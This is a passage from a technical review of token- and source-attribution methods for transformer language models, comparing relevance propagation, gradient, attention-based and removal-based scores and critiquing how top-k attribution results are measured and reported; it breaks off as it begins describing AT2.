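Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the input tokens, whereas gradient methods measure how that score would change. LRP starts with the logit of the prediction and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input tokens. In a linear layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to a neuron with relevance 5, they receive 3 and 2. Under the usual rule, a nonlinear activation passes its relevance back unchanged. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, although *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions for transformers left out the MLP blocks.

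Attention complicates relevance propagation because a head multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. An earlier variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead send half to the weights and half to the values. They propagate the weights' half back through the softmax with a linear approximation, then split it equally between queries and keys. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes this as input × gradient with altered derivatives at certain layers, which takes about as much computation as a single backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5.

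The equal split makes the relevance scores depend partly on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. A network that computes (2 × 3) × 4 = 24 gives half the relevance to the 4 and splits the other half between the 2 and the 3, so the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The two networks compute the same function, so the different scores violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with identical input-output behaviour get identical explanations. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 in both networks, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

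To test this on a trained model, You et al. built two small image classifiers with attention but no softmax, so that they could group the matrix products either way without changing the function. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out, so invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with removal. In a standard transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how much the violation matters there.

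They then compared the methods on BERT, a 2018 language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The SST dataset has single sentences, and IMDB has longer reviews. The deletion gap in the table compares removing tokens from least to most relevant with removing them in the opposite order. The gap is larger when a method better separates important tokens from unimportant ones.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Same, IMDB | Deletion gap, SST | Same, IMDB |
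|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP does not propagate relevance through the attention weights, but it agrees better with leave-one-out on SST than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The rule relies on the softmax's slope at the observed match scores, which poorly predicts the effect of removing a token when the scores are large but similar. Skipping the rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

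I think the deletion columns deserve as much attention as the correlations.

Leave-one-out ranks tokens worse on this test than either form of LRP on both datasets, probably because the test removes many tokens together and leave-one-out scores redundant ones too low. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore shows that LRP doesn't estimate the effect of single removals, but LRP's ranking can still be useful. This evidence comes from a classifier, and text generation may differ.

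### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues return to the plain gradient but vary the quantity they differentiate. Let $y$ be the model's final hidden vector, from which it computes the logits, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The influence of token $t$ is

$$\text{Influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|$$

where $v$ is a direction in the space of $y$. Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen word, so it is the gradient norm of that logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ most alters the whole distribution over next tokens. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, because a longer $y$ makes the distribution more sharply peaked. Each takes one backward pass.

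Their test replaced the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and averaged the change in the correct token's log-probability. It used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the last word depends on distant clues, and a set of German–English translations. On LAMBADA with Llama-3.2 1B, the log-probability fell by 0.26 for random tokens, 1.19 for integrated gradients, 1.28 for input × gradient and 1.32 for Fisher Scope. Across six models and both datasets, the best scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of 12 comparisons. It lost one, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, where the log-probability fell by 1.34 for integrated gradients and 1.20 for Fisher Scope.

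Most of these margins are small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random choice, and none of the baselines used removal to find its tokens. It is more surprising that Fisher and Temperature Scope did so well without using the target. They give the same scores for any target word, so they can't explain why the model wrote "21" and not "27".

### HETA's second-order terms

Pramanik and colleagues address flat gradients with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope itself changes. HETA's score for token $i$ is

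$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$S_i$ measures the size of the Hessian entries for token $i$, which HETA estimates with random vectors. $I_i$ uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far masking token $i$ shifts the distribution over next tokens. The gate $M_i$ combines the sizes of the value vectors with attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers. By default, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

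Second derivatives offer limited help. In the saturating example, adding the second-order term raises the estimated drop from 0.14 to 0.71, still far below 4.0. In the flat region of Pramanik and colleagues' example, the second derivatives are also zero. $S_i$ also discards signs, so it doesn't complete the estimate of a removal. $I_i$ does come from an actual removal, but it needs a masked run for every token. HETA therefore supplements removal rather than replacing it.

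HETA's reported results are hard to interpret. Soft-NC perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how far the output distribution shifts. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of long-range word dependencies, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method scored 2.05. On an ordinary deletion test with the same model and data, HETA scored 0.60, the runner-up 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52. A third measure subtracts the share of the score on an irrelevant passage from the share on the evidence. Those shares sum to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. The reported runtime is also implausible, because processing 1,000 examples of 512 tokens in 455 seconds would mean more than 1,100 masked runs of GPT-J per second on one GPU.

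The most relevant test replaced the internal contributions of highly ranked tokens with those from a reference run. On GPT-J, HETA's ranking correlated at 0.78 with the resulting changes in log-probability, compared with 0.41 for token gradients and 0.53 for HETA without the gate. This supports combining several signals, but given the other figures, the result needs independent replication.

### A needle in 10,000 tokens

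Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on prompts where they knew which text mattered. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in unrelated essays, asked for the password, and checked that the model answered correctly. Their hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the hidden sentence and the question. The six existing methods included two based on gradients. TokenSHAP samples Shapley values, AtMan suppresses attention to tokens, TDD reads hidden states as predictions over the vocabulary, and AT2 uses a learned weighting of attention heads. These are the hit ratios for Mistral-7B:

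| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Input × gradient | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention-bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% |

At 10,000 tokens, all six existing methods assigned more than 90% of their score to irrelevant text. The gradient methods did worst, but methods that intervene on the prompt or the attention also failed.

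Much of the decline is dilution, because the relevant text is about 72 tokens long in both columns while the irrelevant text grows tenfold. AT2 gave the relevant tokens 2.8 times an even share in the short prompts and 7.8 times in the long ones, so by that standard it became more selective. Small scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens can add up to most of the total even when the right tokens rank first. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores from long question-answering prompts. Qwen3-14B still answered 56% correctly with AT2's ranking and 41% with the gradient norm's, against 3.6% for the uninformative baseline. A low hit ratio is a good reason not to read a heat map as a set of proportions, but it is weaker evidence about whether the top few tokens are right.

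Attention-bias optimisation (ABO) is Zhang and colleagues' own proposal. It adds a learned number $\alpha_i$ to the match score of token $i$ in every head and layer, before the softmax, and chooses these numbers to minimise

$$-\log p_\alpha(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. In the second, $\sigma$ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and the penalty keeps most of these values low. The learned biases serve as the scores. ABO had the highest hit ratios, perhaps partly because the penalty favours concentrated scores, which tend to raise the hit ratio. At 10,000 tokens, about 85% of its score still fell on irrelevant text. It also needs a separate optimisation for each prompt, and its results vary between runs.

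ABO does intervene on the model, but it identifies tokens that would make the target more likely if the model attended to them more. The model may not have used those tokens at all in its original run. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model got a percentage problem wrong because it overlooked the word "remaining", and a manual bias towards that word corrected the answer. The same method corrected 45 of 50 such errors.

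### Which methods estimate an intervention?

A score estimates an intervention if it predicts the result of a specified change to the input or the model. By that test, the methods differ as follows:

| Method | Change whose effect it estimates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, Jacobian Scopes | A tiny nudge to one token's embedding | One forward and one backward pass |
| Input × gradient | Replacing one embedding with zeros, extrapolated from the local slope | One forward and one backward pass |
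| Integrated gradients | Replacing all embeddings with the baseline; the path determines how tokens share the effect | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path |
| CP-LRP, AttnLRP | None: they redistribute the output score | One forward and one backward pass |
| HETA | Masking one token, mixed with curvature and attention terms that don't estimate removal | A masked run per token, plus the Hessian estimates |
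| ABO | Raising attention to tokens, not removing them | An optimisation for each prompt |

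## How is a top-k attribution scored?

Every method so far gives each source a score, but a person checking an answer usually looks only at the few highest. A top-k attribution lists the k sources with the highest scores. Researchers can test it by removing the listed sources, or keeping only those, and measuring the effect on the target. They can also compare the list with sources a person has marked as evidence. Each kind of test has several metrics, and a ranking that does well on one can do badly on another.

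In the earlier invented example, A and B state the same fact and C matters a little. Leave-one-out ranks C first (0.5, against 0.1 each for A and B), while Shapley values rank it last (0.5, against 2.0 each), as does ContextCite's linear fit.

### Removing the top k

Write $T_k$ for the k sources that a method scores highest. The top-k drop is

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus T_k)$$

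and a larger drop is better. With all three sources present, the target has a log-probability of −0.1. At k = 1, leave-one-out removes C, which lowers it to −0.6, a drop of 0.5. The Shapley ranking removes one of the duplicates and gets a drop of only 0.1. At k = 2, leave-one-out removes C and one duplicate, but the other duplicate still supplies the fact, so the drop is 0.6. The Shapley ranking removes both copies, and the drop is 4.0.

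The top-k drop depends only on which sources are in the top k. It doesn't reflect their order, the sizes of their scores, or any sources ranked lower, including any that made the target less likely.

Papers often report the drop in different units. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure it on the log-probability of the whole response, so a long response can show a larger drop than a short one. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of multimodal models, divides the drop by the number of tokens in the response. A drop of 0.4 per token over a 50-token answer is 20 in total. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses the relative change in log-probability after removing the attributed text. If the denominator is the original log-probability, a fall from −0.1 to −0.6 counts as 500% and a fall from −10 to −10.5 as 5%, although both multiply the answer's probability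 by 0.61.

Both terms of the drop should also come from the same procedure. Yan and colleagues generated responses by always picking the most likely token, then replayed them with teacher forcing. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the most likely token in the replay matched the generated token at only 81% to 88% of positions, because of rounding in half-precision arithmetic. They therefore compared two replays, one with the sources and one without, instead of reusing the probabilities from generation.

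### Keeping only the top k

The reverse test removes everything except the top k and measures the loss:

$$\text{loss}_k = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid T_k)$$

Here a smaller number is better. Removal and its reverse became a standard pair with ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. It evaluates models that give a rationale, meaning a piece of the input that should justify the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues called the fall in the predicted label's probability after removing the rationale comprehensiveness, and the fall after removing everything else sufficiency. ERASER dealt with labels, such as whether a film review is positive. The top-k drop applies comprehensiveness to the log-probability of generated text.

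In the example, leave-one-out keeps only C at k = 1, and the target falls by 4.0 to −4.1. The Shapley ranking keeps one duplicate, and the target falls by only 0.6. At k = 2, leave-one-out keeps C and one duplicate, for a drop of 0.1, while the Shapley ranking keeps both duplicates, for a drop of 0.5. At each k, the ranking that did better on the removal test does worse on this one, because removing a fact requires removing every copy, while one copy is enough to keep it.

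Keeping only a few sources can also give a misleading score. If the model can produce the answer from its weights alone, the target may stay likely whichever sources remain, so an arbitrary list will look sufficient.

### Removal curves

A curve avoids the choice of a single k. One removes the highest-scoring source, then the top two, and so on up to K, and averages the drops:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{drop}_k$$

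AOPC, the "area over the perturbation curve", is the average drop in log-probability over the K removal steps. With K = 3, leave-one-out's drops are 0.5, 0.6 and 4.5, which average 1.9, and the Shapley ranking's are 0.1, 4.0 and 4.5, which average 2.9. Averaging drops in probability instead gives 0.55 and 0.62, which reduces the Shapley ranking's advantage from 54% to 13%. A full curve ends with every source removed, so its last term is the same for every ranking.

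Some tests also remove sources starting with the lowest-scored and report the gap between the two curves, as You et al. did with BERT. Others start from an empty prompt and add sources, highest-scored first, which turns the keeping test into a curve.

Pramanik and colleagues define one of their scores as the area under the probability curve as tokens are removed, most relevant first, and they mark higher values as better. But a good ranking makes that curve fall quickly, leaving a small area under it, so either the definition or the stated direction must be wrong.

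### Predicting random removals

The linear datamodeling score doesn't involve k at all. Take m random ablations $v_1, \dots, v_m$, written as vectors of ones and zeros as in ContextCite, and let $\tau$ be the vector of a method's scores. Then

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\bigl(\{p(Y \mid X_{v_j})\},\; \{\tau \cdot v_j\}\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation and $\tau \cdot v_j$ is the sum of the scores of the sources still present. LDS rewards a method for putting whole sets of sources in the right order, and a method can earn most of it without getting the top few right.

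Over all eight subsets of A, B and C, leave-one-out has an LDS of 0.85 and the Shapley values have an LDS of 0.93. Leave-one-out's largest error is predicting that C alone supports the target better than A and B together. The Shapley values produce a milder error by ranking A and B together above C with one duplicate, the reverse of the true order.

If leave-one-out's scores for A and B rose from 0.1 to 0.3, C would still come first, so every metric that depends only on the ranking would stay the same, but the LDS would rise to 0.93.

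Giving all three sources the same score does even better, with an LDS of 0.96, because the target tends to be more likely when more sources remain. With so few sources, the number remaining predicts most of the effect, so an LDS on a short prompt means little without the equal-score result for comparison. If only two of 98 sources matter, and they matter equally, the number remaining has a correlation of only about 0.14 with the effect.

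### Comparing the list with marked evidence

Let $E$ be the set of sources that someone has marked as evidence. The usual scores are

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap E|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall@}k = \frac{|T_k \cap E|}{|E|}$$

and the hit rate, which is the share of examples where the top k contain at least one marked source. If annotators marked A and B, leave-one-out finds one of them at k = 2, for a precision and recall of one half, while the Shapley ranking finds both and scores 1 on each. The hit rate at 2 can't separate the rankings, because each finds at least one. The choice of k also sets ceilings. With one marked source and k = 5, precision can't exceed 0.2, and with three marked sources and k = 1, recall can't exceed one third.

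Other scores use the whole ranking. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a marked source ranks above an unmarked one. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the positions of the marked sources. Leave-one-out puts A and B in second and third place, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58.

The marks don't have to come from people. For AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues took them from exact leave-one-out. If exact leave-one-out marked only source C, the leave-one-out ranking would have an average precision of 1 and the Shapley ranking would have 0.33.

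Pramanik and colleagues also use interventions as the standard. In their test with contributions from a reference run, they count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens change the target's log-probability by less than 0.01. On GPT-J, the share was 12% for their own method, HETA, and 35% for token gradients. Subtracting this share from one gives a precision at 10 that needs no annotator. Like leave-one-out, this measure doesn't account for redundancy between tokens.

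### Causal Pass@k

Causal Pass@k, also from Pramanik and colleagues, is a hit rate measured after an intervention:

1. Take a context that contains the evidence for the target and a matched context that doesn't.
2. At one middle layer, copy value vectors from the context with the evidence into the other one.
3. Rank the tokens with the attribution method.
4. Count a success if at least one of the top k tokens lies in the evidence span, and report the share of successes.

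With k = 5 and four models, HETA scored highest at 0.86, followed by ReAgent at 0.68. ContextCite scored 0.58 and attention rollout 0.41. These figures come from the same paper as the implausible results described earlier, so they also need replication.

This design is useful because the experimenter planted the evidence and knows where it is. But a method gets full marks for finding one evidence token, even if the other four tokens it picks are irrelevant, and the score doesn't measure how much the target depends on the tokens found. If 10 of 100 tokens were evidence, five random tokens would include at least one of them 42% of the time. The published comparison doesn't include a random ranking to show the actual chance level. A method that reruns the model on shortened text, as ContextCite does, also has to keep the copied vectors in place during the reruns, or it will explain a different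 computation.

### The winner depends on k and on the score

These are the results for the invented example, with the average for a random choice of sources:

| Score | Leave-one-out (C first) | Shapley (A and B first) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Top-2 drop | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Loss when keeping the top 1 (lower is better) | 4.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Loss when keeping the top 2 (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
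| Average drop over k = 1, 2, 3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| LDS | 0.85 | 0.93 | – |
| Precision at 1, with A and B marked | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Recall at 2, with A and B marked | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

In each of the first four rows, the lower-scoring ranking does worse than a random choice. Averaging over subsets would therefore look worse than guessing if a paper reported only the top-1 drop, and leave-one-out would look worse than guessing if it reported only the top-2 drop.

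Yan and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in a real model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They adapted leave-one-out and ContextCite to documents made up of 15 quotes, some of them images, and to recordings cut into units of about one second. Their main score is lift, the drop from hiding a method's top sources minus the average drop from hiding equally many random ones:

| Input | Amount hidden | Leave-one-out | ContextCite |
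|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 quote | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Documents | 2 quotes | 0.368 | 0.389 |
| Documents | 3 quotes | 0.380 | 0.431 |
| Audio | 10% | 0.090 | 0.087 |
| Audio | 50% | 0.064 | 0.071 |
| Video | 10% | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| Video | 50% | 0.020 | 0.031 |

Leave-one-out scores higher than ContextCite on all three kinds of input when the test hides the least, and lower on all three when it hides the most. Its leads are tiny, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the difference between the two methods. ContextCite's relative advantage is largest on video, which fits the redundancy explanation, since neighbouring seconds of video show much the same thing. The ranking also depends on the metric when attributions are scored against evidence that annotators marked. On the documents, annotators had marked leave-one-out's top quote in 65.7% of cases and ContextCite's in 64.2%,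 but ContextCite had the higher AUROC, 0.743 against 0.721.

### Advantages built into the test

Leave-one-out is guaranteed to find the largest drop only at k = 1. A method with the same guarantee at k = 2 would have to try every pair. A HotpotQA prompt of 42 sentences has 861 pairs and about 850,000 sets of five. Removing the top source, scoring the rest again and repeating takes fewer trials, but in the example this removes C and then one duplicate, for the same drop of 0.6 as before. In *JOPA*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) object that earlier attempts to explain whole generated texts often treat the parts of the prompt independently, and they propose attributing the output to those parts jointly.

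The guarantee at k = 1 also requires the method and the test to remove sources in the same way. Any method fitted with the test's removal operation has an advantage over one fitted without it. Yan and colleagues fitted both leave-one-out and ContextCite with the same placeholders and target text as their test, so they treat the two as a practical upper bound rather than as ordinary competitors.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) measured this advantage directly, though for model components rather than sources. It trained one ranking of components by intervening on everything outside the top k, and another by intervening on the top k themselves. The first did better on the benchmark's main scores, which also intervene outside the top k, while the second did better when the test intervened on the top k. The paper calls both results unsurprising, but they mean that a method's lead on a removal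 test may partly reflect how it was trained.

### Controls for how much text goes missing

Removing any sources damages the prompt, so the drop from removing the top k should be compared with the drop from removing k random ones. In Yan and colleagues' audio results, hiding the 10% of a clip that their attention-based method ranked highest lowered the response's log-probability by 0.112 per token, and hiding the top 50% lowered it by 0.208. Hiding the same number of random seconds lowered it by 0.056 and 0.149, so the lift over random was about 0.06 both times, even though the drop nearly doubled.

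The random draws add noise. Yan and colleagues use three draws per question, and in two runs of the same audio test, the drop for the top units was identical but the lift was 0.069 in one run and 0.077 in the other.

The replacement can do more damage than the loss of the source. When Yan and colleagues hid one random text passage behind blank tokens, the response lost 0.03 per token. When they replaced every token of the passage with the same average embedding, it lost 1.70, whichever passage they chose. Every attribution method would get a large drop with such a replacement, and we would learn little about the passage from it.

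The random control hides the same number of sources, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. In the documents, an image takes up hundreds of tokens and a text passage a few dozen. The top-ranked quote was 1.6 times the average length for leave-one-out, 1.7 times for ContextCite and 1.9 times for the attention-based method, so hiding it removed more of the input than the random control did. Long quotes may matter more, and the marked evidence was also longer than average, so this difference in length doesn't make the lifts wrong. A control that hid the same number of tokens would show how much of the lift comes from length alone.

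A source can also affect the whole reply rather than the target sentence in particular. To check for this, Yan and colleagues subtract the average drop in the reply's other sentences from the drop in the target sentence. One of their baselines ranks sources by embedding similarity to the target. On audio, hiding the seconds it ranked highest caused a drop in the target sentence that was 0.031 larger than the drop from hiding random seconds, but only 0.005 larger than the average drop in the other sentences. For leave-one-out, the differences were 0.133 and 0.105.

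### Marked evidence shows support, not use

Precision, recall and AUROC against human marks measure corroborative attribution, so a method can score well by finding relevant text, even if it ignores the model. In the documents, embedding similarity had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than both leave-one-out and ContextCite. But hiding its top two quotes gave a lift of only 0.216, compared with 0.368 for leave-one-out and 0.389 for ContextCite. Hiding the human-marked quotes, about three per question, gave a lift of 0.211. Ranking the three methods by agreement with annotators would therefore put them in the wrong order for identifying what the model relied on.

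A scoring rule can also be based on the assumption that a model uses only the tokens needed for a correct answer. For one of their datasets, Pramanik and colleagues joined an irrelevant story to a science passage and had two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, label the tokens in the science passage that were necessary for a correct answer. If a word in the story did influence the model being explained, a method that correctly identified that word would lose points.

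### Top-k sources and top-k heads

"Top-k" can also refer to attention heads. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads and measuring the drop shows which parts of the model the target depends on, but not which sentence its content came from. Values of k aren't comparable between heads and sentences either, since ten heads are 1% of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, while ten sentences are 24% of 42.

Source attribution and head attribution are easy to confuse when a method uses heads to score sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) learn one coefficient for each head, which sets how much to rely on that head's attention weights when predicting the effect of removing a source. Ranking the coefficients shows which heads' attention is useful for this prediction, but not whether disabling those heads would change the output. The top-k drop in the same paper is measured by removing sources, not heads.

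### What a report of a top-k result should state

One of the ContextCite results above comes from 400 answers by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Hiding the two highest-scoring of 15 quotes lowered the log-probability of the whole answer by 0.389 per token more than hiding two random quotes (averaged over three draws). Both this test and the 32 ablations used to fit the method hid quotes behind black images or blank tokens of the same length.

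This version gives the model, the target, the type and number of sources, k, how the sources were removed, the unit of measurement, the control and any overlap between fitting and testing. Leaving out any of these would make the score hard to compare with another paper's. The report should also include results at a few more values of k and from the keeping test, because redundancy can reverse the order of two methods in either. If it gives precision or recall, it should identify who marked the evidence and what they were asked to mark.

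The written-out result still omits how many tokens the top two quotes and the random two contained, and how much the result varied between answers. The variation matters because an average can hide it. In a keeping test on 246 video questions, a single question with a loss of 11 per token for the baseline's choice dominated the average difference between two methods. Reporting the share of examples in which the list beat a random one guards against this.

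## How are attention weights turned into source scores, and how well do they do?

To score 15 quotes by leave-one-out, Yan and colleagues had to run the model 16 extra times per question. A score based on attention weights needs no extra run. The difficulty is the number of weights. When Llama-3.1-8B writes a 50-token answer, its 1,024 heads produce 51,200 rows of weights, each covering the whole prompt. Most attention-based source scores reduce these rows to one number per source with some version of the same sum:

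$$a_j = \sum_{t \in Y}\; \sum_{h} w_h \sum_{i \in S_j} \alpha^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

Here $\alpha^{(h)}_{t,i}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives to position $i$ when the model predicts target token $t$, $S_j$ is the set of positions in source $j$, and $w_h$ is the weight of head $h$ in the source score. Building such a score requires choosing which heads and generated tokens to include and how to combine the positions within a source.

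### Which heads, and which generated tokens?

Average attention gives every head in every layer the same $w_h$. It was the attention baseline in the ContextCite comparison, where it came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Other methods use only some of the heads. Yan and colleagues' OmniTrace counts all heads in the last third of the layers equally and ignores the rest. When it used only the last layer on Qwen3-Omni-30B, it lost more than half of its lift (the extra drop from hiding the top sources rather than random ones) on every kind of input. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) applies selected heads to long documents, also without training.

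The generated tokens are normally those of the target, and each counts equally, so "the" matters as much as "21". A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so the weights that helped to produce "21" are in the row of the preceding token. The row at "21" itself is used to predict the next token. OmniTrace uses the row used to predict each token, while *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the rows at the response's own tokens, which are one step later. This makes little difference over a long response, but for a one-token target it would replace the only relevant row.

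### Votes or summed weight?

One way to summarise a row is to give one vote to the source of the position with the highest weight. The alternative is to add up all the weight on each source, as in the formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one second of video takes up 200 positions with a weight of 0.002 each, and one word of the question has a weight of 0.05. The word gets the vote because its position has the highest weight, but the video has a total weight of 0.40, eight times the word's.

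Yan and colleagues compared votes with summed attention weight on 1,000 questions from NExT-GQA, a video question dataset in which annotators marked the seconds that show the answer. They measured agreement with the annotators on the 655 questions that the model answered correctly. Ranking the seconds by votes gave an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.52 in every layer, which is chance level, while ranking them by summed weight reached 0.60. When any position in the prompt could win the vote, a position in the question's text won about 98% of the time.

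An AUROC of 0.60 is still modest. On separate test questions the finished method reached 0.64, but annotators had marked its top-ranked second only 23.0% of the time, compared with 21.5% for a random second. Summed attention weight can roughly locate the right part of the video, but not the exact second.

The removal test is more relevant to what the model used. This table gives the lift for a version of voting that also filters the votes, followed by the lift for summed weight:

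| Model | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.009 / 0.016 | 0.067 / 0.069 | 0.346 / 0.348 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.027 / 0.027 | 0.020 / 0.143 | 0.079 / 0.105 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.020 / 0.033 | 0.112 / 0.112 | 0.323 / 0.316 |

Voting was developed on Qwen2.5-Omni, and it fails badly on MiniCPM-o's audio. It looks level on MiniCPM-o's video, but keeping only the seconds with the most votes lowered the response's probability more than keeping only random seconds. Yan and colleagues say that votes and summed weight agree for text because a text source is only a few tokens long. The document results for the two Qwen models fit this claim, but about a third of the quotes in those documents are images, and the paper doesn't test text alone.

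### The effect of source length

Summing attention weights favours long sources. In the documents, OmniTrace's scores for Qwen2.5-Omni had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the length of the quote. The effects measured by leave-one-out had a correlation of only 0.09 with length, so most of the preference for long quotes doesn't reflect what the model depends on.

Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects for length. The correlation with length became −0.60, and the lift fell from 0.348 to 0.224. On MiniCPM-o, however, dividing improved the scores for single sentences, so no correction for length works on every model.

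The bias is mostly between individual quotes rather than between images and text. Images made up 74% of the source tokens in the documents but received 47% of the attention weight, which is close to the 47% to 48% of the total effect that leave-one-out and ContextCite assigned to them.

### OmniTrace on the model it was tuned on

Yan and colleagues report that OmniTrace reaches 77% to 96% of leave-one-out's lift on Qwen2.5-Omni. That range is for hiding 20% of a recording or two quotes. The share changes with the amount hidden and with the method used for comparison:

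| Input | Amount hidden | OmniTrace's lift | Share of leave-one-out's | Share of ContextCite's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 10% | 0.007 | 50% | 54% |
| Video | 20% | 0.016 | 96% | about 100% |
| Video | 50% | 0.027 | 135% | 87% |
| Audio | 10% | 0.060 | 67% | 69% |
| Audio | 20% | 0.077 | 77% | 78% |
| Audio | 50% | 0.057 | 89% | 80% |
| Documents | 1 quote | 0.285 | 90% | 92% |
| Documents | 2 quotes | 0.351 | 95% | 90% |
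| Documents | 3 quotes | 0.379 | about 100% | 88% |

OmniTrace reaches a larger share of leave-one-out's lift as the test hides more, partly because leave-one-out handles redundancy badly and falls behind. On documents, OmniTrace's lift stays at around 90% of ContextCite's, which is a good result for a method that needs no extra runs of the model. The effects differ greatly in size. A lift of 0.351 means that hiding the top two quotes leaves each token of the response with about 70% of the probability it has after hiding two random quotes. For video, the figure is 98%.

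For single sentences, OmniTrace keeps 93% of leave-one-out's lift on documents, 83% on audio and about 60% on video. The total weight that a sentence puts on all sources also correlates with how much the sentence depends on them, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for both audio and documents but only 0.26 for video. OmniTrace can therefore leave a sentence without a source when no unit stands out. By default, it labels a unit only if its score is at least 1.5 times the average of the other units of the same kind, and 14% of the audio responses had no labelled unit.

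### The same setting on another model

Yan and colleagues then applied the same setting to MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model from a different family. They also trained a version with a separate weight for every head, fitted to predict the effects of 32 random ablations per question. These are the lifts for hiding 20% of a recording or two quotes:

| Method on MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Video | Audio | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
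| OmniTrace, equal weights in the late layers | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 |
| OmniTrace, trained head weights | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.432 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 0.050 | 0.193 | 0.453 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.248 |

On documents, weighting the attention heads equally did less than half as well as embedding similarity, which doesn't use the model's internals. Training the head weights quadrupled the lift, to 96% of the lift from leave-one-out. Both weightings use attention from the same response, so the information was already there, but in other heads. About four fifths of the trained weight was on layers that the default setting leaves out.

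Some of this gain may come from fitting the weights to the task as well as to the model. Yan and colleagues trained the weights on four fifths of each test set and scored the remaining fifth, so the training and scoring questions were of the same type. The default setting, by contrast, had been chosen on videos with Qwen2.5-Omni. On that model, training made little difference, and the default achieved about 95% of the trained version's lift on audio and documents.

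Yan and colleagues also used interventions to choose the default setting, comparing several candidates in the removal test on 200 development questions. Once chosen, the setting needs no training, but they found no way to tell from the attention weights alone that it would work on Qwen2.5-Omni's documents and fail on MiniCPM-o's. They leave open whether a rule could select the right heads without ablation data.

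### AT2: one coefficient per head

The trained version of OmniTrace follows AT2 ("attribution with attention"), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed in 2025 for text. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head, then applies the same coefficients to every new response. It works as follows:

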